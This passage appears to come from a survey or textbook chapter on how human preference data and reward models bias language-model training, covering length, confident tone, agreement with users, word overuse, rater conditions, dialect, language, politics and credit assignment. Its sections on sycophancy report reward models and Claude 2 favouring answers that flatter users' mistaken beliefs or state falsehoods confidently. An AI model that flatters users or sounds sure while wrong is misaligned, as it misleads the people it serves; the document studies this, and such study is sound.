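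Raters may prefer a longer answer because it contains more information, which is not a bias. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until the responses began to repeat themselves. Length bias is only the part of the preference that the content does not justify, and the percentages in the table do not separate it from the rest. Singhal and colleagues tried to separate them by discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had learned little apart from length. On Stack, however, training with the balanced data made the policy's answers shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to the output of ordinary reward training 57% of the time.

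These experiments used seven-billion-parameter models from 2023. The RM-Bench results from 2024 show a similar effect for length and formatting, with many reward models scoring elaborate wrong answers above plain right ones. Lambert considers verbosity and formatting habits easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy. He also mentions prefix bias, in which the opening of a response influences the choice too much.

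### Assertive tone

Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. In hidden instructions, they told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and uncertain, or gave no guidance on tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table excludes refusals.

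| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers | Misrepresented prompts found by crowdworkers | Misrepresented prompts found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The assertive texts contained the most factual errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Crowdworkers reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious texts and 9% for assertive ones. The cautious texts had fewer real errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

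The researchers checked only 300 texts across five styles, so 24.6% corresponds to about 14 texts with errors. They also knew what they were testing for. But the gap is wide and appears for both kinds of error.

Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68), and the cautious texts scored worst. The correlation alone cannot show whether a confident tone raises the score or good answers sound more confident. If raters do penalise caution, that would help explain why reward models give lower scores when "I'm not entirely sure" precedes an answer, even a wrong one. In the newsletter example, answer B states its falsehood with no sign of doubt.

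### Agreement with the user

Answer B also repeats what the user already believes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters reward this. They took 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic had collected for training assistants. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful, more polite, more in line with the user's beliefs and so on, for 23 features in all. The researchers then fitted a formula of this form:

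P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α measures how strongly that feature affects the choice. The formula predicted the rater's choice on 71.3% of the pairs left out of the fitting, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though truthfulness also helped. With the other features held equal, no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The estimates depend on GPT-4's labels, and a feature not on the list could account for part of the effect.

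Sharma and colleagues also tested responses to users who stated one of 266 common misconceptions. They paired a persuasive response that agreed with the user with one that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeing response higher 95% of the time. The crowdworkers weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so flattery can hardly explain their errors, but persuasive arguments probably do.

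Reward training had mixed effects on sycophancy in Claude 2. The model became more likely to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes about who had written a poem. But it was already somewhat sycophantic when reward training began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

Agreeing with the user is often right, so a measure that counts every agreement as sycophancy will overstate the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model rate how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched those of human annotators about 92% of the time. The researchers applied this method to HH-RLHF, to votes by visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a set of comparisons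 by annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters favoured the more agreeable response only modestly overall, and often when the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap in its favour was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The Chatbot Arena votes fit that conclusion less well. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap there was 23.4 points, larger than for valid facts, although this figure may rest on little more than 100 comparisons. The gap for such claims was 3.4 points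 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

The three datasets differ in their raters, prompts and instructions, so no one can say which difference matters most. A reward model could also learn the wrong lesson from good ratings. If most users in the data are right, and raters correctly favour responses that agree with them, the model may learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

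### Favourite words

Raters may also favour particular words. In PubMed, a database of biomedical research, "delves" rose from 0.2 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14 in 2024, most likely because researchers had begun writing with chatbots. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words whose use had risen in a similar way. To test whether raters prefer these words, they had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts in which one abstract used at least three of the words and the other used none, and asked 201 people in India to choose between them.

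Across 607 ratings, people slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could have been due to chance. They did dislike abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had learned to associate the word with AI. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that their method partly explains the inconclusive result, since adding "surpasses" to an abstract that makes no comparison makes the abstract worse.

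Juzek and Ward improved the design in a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which began with two versions of a small Llama model from Meta. Llama Base has learned only to predict text, while Llama Instruct has had further training, including direct preference optimisation. Each model received the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and continued them. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's continuations and 51.4 times in Instruct's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4 to 125 times per million.

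The percentage for "nuanced" looks so large partly because Base hardly used the word. Each set of continuations had a little over two million words, so Base used it about once and Instruct about a hundred times. A few increases are accidental, such as the one for "radar", which came from abstracts about radar. But the overall pattern is strong, since Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and used 813 of them more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

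Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer texts with such words. They gave each word a score equal to its percentage increase divided by 1,000, so one "nuanced" adds about 8.3 to a text's score and one "revolutionize" about 1.2. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each abstract from them. After removing versions that were too long or short, or that contained notorious words such as "delve", the researchers paired the highest-scoring version of each abstract with the lowest. They kept the 30 pairs with the largest score differences. The high-scoring versions in these pairs had an average score of 7.2 and an average length of 105 words, compared with 1.7 and 104 words for the low-scoring versions.

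AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries there where English is widely used. About 90% were from Africa. Each person was to judge 20 pairs, plus five items that checked attention and language skills. Raters preferred the versions rich in the favoured words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

The ratings are not independent, because each person judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. If they were independent, chance would produce so large a difference in fewer than one in a hundred studies. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. They estimated the preference at 0.524 and reported it as highly significant, but they tested it against zero rather than 0.5, the share expected from coin flips. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, and chance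 alone would produce a deviation at least that large about 13% of the time. The experiment therefore supports the preference less strongly than its headline result suggests.

High-scoring versions that contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, also lost more often than they won. They won only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% for high-scoring versions in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" did. If so, raters can come to like a word less once they recognise it as typical of AI.

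Even if a preference of 52.4% were real, raters would not notice it in their own choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the favoured version by 2.6.

The results exclude nearly half of the 400 recruits, because 11 completed too few items, 158 failed the attention checks and 18 answered too fast too often. Rates like this are common in online studies, and the exclusion rules did not depend on which version a person preferred. Including people who clicked at random would have pulled the result towards 50%. But the exclusions make the sample less like a hurried workforce. Juzek and Ward suspect that rushed raters treat certain words as a quick sign of quality. If so, the excluded people might have shown a stronger preference. Their ratings could help test this, although many of these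 people may not have read the texts.

The comparison of the two models has a different weakness, because Llama Instruct differs from Base in more than preference training. Meta also trained it on example responses, tool use and safety. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause overuse of words, but the example responses could already have contained the overused words. Comparing a model just before and just after preference training would separate the two explanations. Developers of some open models, such as the Tulu 3 family, have released both versions.

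Both halves of the study are consistent with the hypothesis that Llama learned its vocabulary from human raters, but they don't establish it. Nobody outside Meta has shown that the company's own raters preferred these words. The paired texts may also have differed in sentence structure or style, and the effect might be part of a broader typicality bias, a preference for familiar wording of any kind.

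### When raters share the same conditions

Juzek and Ward's suggestion about rushed raters concerns working conditions more than the individual rater, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make a related argument about stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Companies often hire raters through a few contractors, who give large groups the same schedules, pay and material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that distressing work may therefore change what a whole group prefers. They hypothesise that raters under strain come to favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support and delay practical advice.

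The argument starts with a simple formula. Let p be the probability that raters prefer a response under normal conditions, f the fraction of ratings made under strain, and δ the change in the probability that strain causes. Then

observed preference = p + f × δ

If p is 50%, a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, and strain adds 15 percentage points to p, the observed preference is 53%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions does not remove the extra 3 points. The reward model learns a reward difference of 0.12, and with β at 0.1, the policy's odds of giving the favoured response rise by a factor of 3.3.

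Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1. A standard formula from survey research divides the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, which is 20.9. The 1,000 raters then provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, so a developer who treats all 1,000 as independent will be far too confident in the result. The correlation does not cause the 3-point bias, which would exist even if every rater worked alone.

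Agreement checks miss a shared bias because they compare raters only with one another. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the first of two responses, two raters agree 52% of the time. If strain on the raters raises that chance to 75%, they agree 62.5% of the time, and the data look more reliable. Testing the reward model on more ratings from the same workforce also misses the bias, since those ratings share it.

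The same is true of any bias that raters share, as Hosking and colleagues' experiments illustrate. Crowdworkers in the first experiment agreed fairly well about factual errors, but those in the second overlooked most of the factual errors that the researchers found. Collecting more of the same ratings would not reveal such a bias, so a developer needs another check, such as verified facts or raters who work under different conditions.

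The claim that stress changes raters' preferences is still a conjecture. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, some of whom may work for the same contractors as preference raters. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no direct evidence that this strain has changed anyone's ratings, and the numbers in their examples are illustrative. Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for unconditional support grows with how much distressing material they have seen. Testing it requires records of who rated what and when, which AI companies and their contractors hold.

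## Choosing the raters: dialect, language and opinion

The biases described so far push most raters in the same direction. Raters also disagree because they want different things from a text, and then the trained model depends on who the raters are. Suppose 100 people compare two accurate versions of the Great Wall paragraph, one formal and one playful. Sixty choose the formal version and forty the playful one, and all of them would make the same choice again. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this split into a reward difference of 0.41 in favour of the formal version. The table shows the result of applying the exact solution to this difference, assuming that the reference model writes both versions equally often and that readers share the raters' tastes.

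| β | Share of formal paragraphs | Readers who get the version they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| reference model | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |

With β at 0.1, readers who want a playful paragraph receive one less than 2% of the time. Training has still worked correctly, because giving everyone the formal version satisfies 60% of readers, the most any policy can satisfy if it treats all readers alike. To satisfy the rest as well, the policy would need information about the reader.

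The score also doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. A hundred people who hardly care, and who each pick the formal version 60% of the time, would produce the same reward as a group in which 60 people always pick it and 40 never do. A developer can only tell the two cases apart with repeated judgements from the same people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't reflect preferences, because people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) starts from nearly the opposite position, that differences between raters reflect the diversity of human values rather than errors. Both can be right about different ratings. But the inconsistency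 that Ghafouri and colleagues found leaned in particular directions, so a developer who filters out inconsistent raters should check whose opinions the filter removes.

### Preference learning as a vote

With more than two responses, the result can be less intuitive. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed what happens when choices depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example. They proved that the fitted rewards then rank responses by their Borda count, a well-known voting rule:

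BC(a) = the average, over the responses b, of P(a preferred to b)

Response a gets a higher reward than response b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. This is because, at the best fit, the win rate that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for each response, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by reward and ranking by Borda count give the same order. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score, conditions that real training only approximates.

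Suppose the developer adds a third version of the paragraph, plain but friendly. The sixty raters who like formality rank the formal version first, the friendly one second and the playful one third. The other forty rank the friendly version first, the playful one second and the formal one third.

| Version | Wins against formal | Wins against friendly | Wins against playful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
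| Formal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Friendly | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Playful | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The friendly version gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer the formal one. The fitted reward difference between them is about 0.31, so with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the friendly version against the formal one by about 21. Many people would welcome this compromise, since nobody ranks the friendly version last. The friendly version wins only because the playful version was in the comparison, and without the playful version, the formal one wins 60 to 40. The outcome therefore depends on the developer's choice of drafts as well as the choice of raters.

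The sixty could also change the result by lying. If they claimed to prefer the playful version to the friendly one, the friendly version's average would fall to 40% and the formal version would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by one point for 80% of users and raises it by twenty points for the other 20%. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 points, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons. No algorithm can reliably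 fix this from comparisons alone, because even unlimited comparisons do not always determine which response has the higher average benefit. However, if the hidden differences amount to the same kind of random error on every response, the fitted rewards do recover the correct order under mild conditions.

### Who supplies the ratings

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare three public datasets, including Community Alignment, which they collected themselves. Each has more raters than the 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT.

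| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Shows which rater made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked with several of 21 language models and rated the answers. The sample is still far from representative of the world's population. According to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), all the participants spoke English, over 65% were white, and over 40% came from the United States and the United Kingdom. Community Alignment covers the United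 States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

Some newer datasets focus on one language or region. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) covers 22 Arab League countries, and a professional language company checked the pairs. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, mostly in French. Its developers may later ask voters for optional information about themselves, without which nobody can tell whether a minority of voters wanted something different.

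### How far preferences differ between groups

Participants in PRISM agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, rating each between 86 and 89 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, with little spread. They disagreed about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, with ratings that averaged 54 and were spread across the scale.

The ranking of the 21 models also changed depending on whose ratings were counted. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in the United States, a Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement is probably chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. People in different regions also asked about different things, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because people still disagreed when they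 asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated the choice of raters. They let a small group pick its favourite model, assigned that model to everyone, and measured how well other people had rated it. In the US sample, groups of 100 white people picked models that suited the whole population slightly better than those picked by representative groups, but suited non-white people worse. The population average can therefore improve while a minority is worse off. Even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when participants saw it beside three others, against 25% by chance. The simulation used finished chatbots, so it shows that the choice of raters affects which model is selected, but it did not test the effect on training.

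Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Participants chose between answers to everyday prompts, all generated by language models. The researchers had selected the answers to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People within each country differed widely, so a developer who recruits equal numbers from every country may still miss much of the disagreement.

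### Dialect

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 preference pairs in what it calls White Mainstream English, and on the same pairs converted by a program to African American Language. Every model agreed with the original preferences less often on the converted pairs. The drop averaged four percentage points, reached seven at most, and was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one pair, the two responses to "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" were a refusal and an answer that gave a number. A reward model scored the refusal higher in the mainstream version, but scored the answer "1234" higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

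Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same response in the two varieties. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. (An effect size is the average gap in scores divided by their typical spread, and 0.5 is usually considered medium.) However, the gap may partly reflect awkward English produced by the conversion program. Linguistics students who speak African American Language checked the program's pronunciation rules and gave the results only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets and their translations, six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher and nine the African American Language version. These texts had no prompts and did not resemble chatbot answers, so this test is flawed too.

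*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found mixed results. Eight of its ten reward models gave significantly different scores to African American Language and the standard variety, but the direction changed with the task, and no effect size exceeded 0.25. Words found only in the dialect version received higher scores than words found only in the standard version. Together, the studies support the claim that reward models treat the two varieties differently, but not that they consistently score African American Language lower.

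Mire and colleagues also tested how reward models score replies to prompts in African American Language. All 17 models scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in the user's own variety. It isn't obvious which reply is better, though. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language trusted a chatbot less when it used their variety than when it used standard English.

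None of these experiments trained a policy on the scores. However, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) cites earlier work in which preference training created disparities between dialects of English.

### Languages other than English

Reward models are also less accurate outside English. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated about 2,900 preference pairs into 23 languages and tested 25 scorers. Language models acting as judges lost 3% of their accuracy on average compared with English, while conventional reward models lost more than 8% and in the worst case over 13%. Translation errors explain part of the loss, because scorers did better when the translations were better.

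Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used these translated pairs to study the scores themselves and found a bias in the opposite direction. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew scored near the top, and with the four reward models English scored lowest. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. An answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, although the reward model ranked it below the better answer in both languages.

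An accuracy test misses this bias because it compares responses only within one language. The bias also does little harm in training if every reply is in the language of its prompt, because adding the same amount to every Ukrainian score does not change which Ukrainian response scores highest. The bias matters when the policy can switch languages to earn a higher reward, or when a developer applies one cut-off to all languages, for instance to select responses for further training. With a cut-off at the median score, the share of responses accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Zhou and colleagues warn that policies might learn to switch languages, but they measured only scores.

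They link the higher scores to the scorers' uncertainty in unfamiliar languages, but uncertainty does not explain the whole gap. Pretraining may also contribute, as *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests for the related problem of inconsistent scores across languages.

### Political opinion

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements for *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, in a similar style. Three public reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, but the gap varied by topic. In a regression that combined the three models, right-leaning statements about climate change scored about 1.4 points lower than left-leaning ones, while those about taxation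 scored about 0.1 points higher.

The raters' politics may not be the only reason reward models favor left-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to separate true statements from false ones, after removing political content from the training data. Left-leaning statements still scored higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of 12 cases. Differences in style seemed to explain this for only one of the four datasets.

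A later test complicates the view that reward models lean left. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, took 493 questions from American opinion surveys and had seven reward models score every possible answer. Elle converted the scores for each question into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The scores most closely matched the answers of people from the South and people with less formal education. Groups with more extreme political views matched less well. The method may favour groups whose answers are evenly spread, whatever their opinions, because a reward model that gives all answers similar scores will resemble them. The surveys also covered science and personal relationships, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

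There is evidence that training shifts language models to the political left, but it does not isolate the effect of rewards. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three models before and after they were trained as chatbots. All three began near the political centre and ended near the position of strong Democrats. The training included example answers as well as human preferences, so either could have caused the shift.

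Averages can also hide biases that cancel out. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 27 reward models on stereotypes. Leading models gave higher scores to sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but also to sentences that repeated stereotypes about gender and professions, so their overall bias was near zero. A developer who checks for unequal treatment therefore needs separate results for each group and topic.

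### Ways of handling disagreement

Recruiting raters more widely corrects underrepresentation, such as when a group makes up 30% of readers but supplies 2% of the ratings. It would not help the 40% who wanted a playful newsletter, because the sample already included them in the right proportion.

New raters also cannot choose an answer they are not shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith and others want a secular one, but raters cannot express that difference if all the answers are secular. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When they asked a model for four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

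They then trained policies on both kinds of draft. The prompts came from PRISM, and a language model always chose the answer closer to one particular value. Policies trained on ordinary drafts, even drafts from 21 different models, expressed that value more than the original model did in only about half of comparisons. Policies trained on the deliberately varied drafts did so in roughly 70% to 90%. The same language model also judged the results, so these figures measure what a policy can learn from the drafts, not how well it would suit real people.

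Simply adding text in a neglected dialect may also achieve little. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), researchers translated preference pairs into African American English and trained policies on them. The policies largely kept the biases they acquired in pretraining, although the one trained only on translated pairs changed slightly more than one trained on a mixture.

A developer can instead train separate models for separate groups. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs, then trained a policy for each of five countries. These policies matched the countries' cultural profiles more closely than several alternatives did, cutting the average error by up to 27.7%. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the policies' answers more typical of their national values. One objection is that a national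 model repeats the newsletter problem on a smaller scale. Although the survey data preserved the differences between people in the same country, training one policy on all their preferences favours the answers that win most comparisons. A system with separate models also needs a way to identify which group a user belongs to, and a mistake could give the user a stereotyped answer.

Another approach keeps one policy but changes how preferences are combined. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, so a wide range shows where readers disagree. Training can then maximize the low end of the range. Suppose 60% of readers score a formal paragraph 1 and 40% score it −1, while everyone scores a plain one 0. The formal paragraph has the higher average, 0.2. But if the model fits a bell curve to the scores, the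 formal paragraph's 1st percentile is about −2.1, so maximizing the low end favors the plain one.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of rating gave harmful answers the higher score on 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit them. The cautious rule reduced this to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness. They tested conflicting instructions, not conflicts between social groups, and did not train a policy. For matters of taste, caution has a drawback, because it favours text that nobody dislikes over text that many people love. An alternative rule that gives more weight to people who care strongly would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but it would also give extremists more influence, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge.

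Letting users choose solves the newsletter problem if they say whether they want a formal or a playful paragraph. If they don't, the policy falls back on a default that somebody has to choose. User choice also has limits, since a user who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon should not be able to select a model that agrees. Kirk and colleagues raise the same problem for preferences that work against the interests of the user or other people, and ask which kinds of feedback are legitimate.

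For some questions, any average of the ratings would misrepresent the raters. If half of them think abortion is wrong and half do not, the two positions earn equal reward, just as they would if no rater had an opinion. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* therefore recommends keeping each rater's judgements separate and training reward models that represent several sets of preferences. The policy must still choose a response, and some raters would reject even one that describes both positions. Kirk and colleagues recommend that developers at least disclose disagreements before deciding how to combine the ratings. Disagreements among HH-RLHF's raters can't be recovered from the public data, which has one rating per prompt and no record of who gave it.

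## Training on a single score for a whole passage

Even if every rater agreed and the reward model made no mistakes, training a policy to write would still be hard. A language model typically chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. A response of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, is therefore one of 100,000^200 = 10^1000 possible responses. Training can try only a few responses to each prompt, and each receives a single score that doesn't show which of the 200 choices earned it. Credit assignment is the task of dividing a reward among the choices that led to it.

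### Equal credit for every token

Most policy training uses some version of the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the model's parameters raises the average reward fastest. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, derive the formula. With one reward per response, it is

gradient = average of (R − B) × [∇ log π(y₁|x) + ∇ log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … ]

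The average is over responses that the policy generates. Each term in the square brackets is the change in parameters that makes one token more likely, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. R is the reward for the whole response, and B is a baseline, usually the average reward for that prompt. Subtracting B makes estimates from a few responses less noisy. It leaves the average direction unchanged because the model's token probabilities always add up to one, so a constant push on all of them cancels out. The difference R − B is called the advantage.

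Because the advantage is outside the brackets, every token in the response gets the same credit. Suppose the policy answers the newsletter request like this: "The Great Wall is thousands of kilometres long but only a few metres wide. Nobody could pick it out from the Moon. The story that you can see it from there is not a myth." The stray "not" makes the last sentence contradict the rest of the paragraph, and the reward model gives the paragraph a low score. The update then makes "not" less likely, but it gives the same penalty to "only a few metres wide" and "Nobody could pick it out", which are true.

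Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1, compares several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the group below, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.255.

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Effect on all its tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
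| Accurate and lively | 0.9 | 1.18 | More likely |
| Accurate but dull | 0.7 | 0.39 | Slightly more likely |
| Accurate but rambling | 0.6 | 0 | None |
| Accurate except for the stray "not" | 0.2 | −1.57 | Much less likely |

The true sentences recover only over many responses. If "only a few metres wide" has no influence on the score, it will appear in both good and bad responses, and the pushes for and against it will cancel out on average, but slowly. GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of about 1, so the average push on a harmless phrase is typically still about 0.5 away from zero after four responses that contain it, and 0.1 away after a hundred.

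### Starting from a model that can already write

A policy with random parameters would write random strings of tokens, all equally worthless, so their scores would give training no direction. Pretraining removes this obstacle. If the reference model in effect has two likely tokens to choose from at each position, a 200-token response has about 10^60 likely versions. That is still too many to try, but nearly all of them are readable and some are better than others, so training can learn from the scores of a small sample.

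Training on a single score can strengthen only what the policy already writes occasionally. If every response in a GRPO group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce a success in fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses.

This limit appeared early in machine translation. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) simulated choosing a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The best token received a reward of 2, other tokens the model initially rated as likely received 1, and the rest received 0. Within 100,000 updates, the best token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place,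 its probability hardly changed even after a million updates.

Choshen and colleagues then trained a German-to-English system with BLEU, the word-overlap measure, as the reward. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, it rose to 30.72. A constant reward carries no information about quality, so they suspect that much of the gain came from a side effect. With a constant positive reward and no baseline, training makes every sampled token more likely, and tokens that are already likely are sampled most often. In theory this cancels out, because an unlikely token gets a larger boost when it is sampled, but a short training run ends before that happens often enough. The most likely tokens therefore become even more likely, which can raise BLEU by itself.

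GRPO would not produce this effect, since equal rewards give zero advantage. But it also has few chances to learn the right word when the policy seldom samples it. In the translation system, when the model's first choice was not the word in the reference translation, that word was outside its top three about half the time.

### Whether training adds abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined what reward training can add in areas such as mathematics and code, where solutions can be checked automatically. It compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models caught up and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one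 set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of them within 128 attempts before training than after it.

An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve on one measure while it gets worse on the other.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem 2 in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
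| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

A model with 128 attempts may guess the correct answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models solved. The original model solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning.

Later work suggests that small changes can have large effects. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let an untrained four-billion-parameter model write solutions to competition problems, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, though each replacement could change everything the untrained model wrote after it. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained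 model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain.

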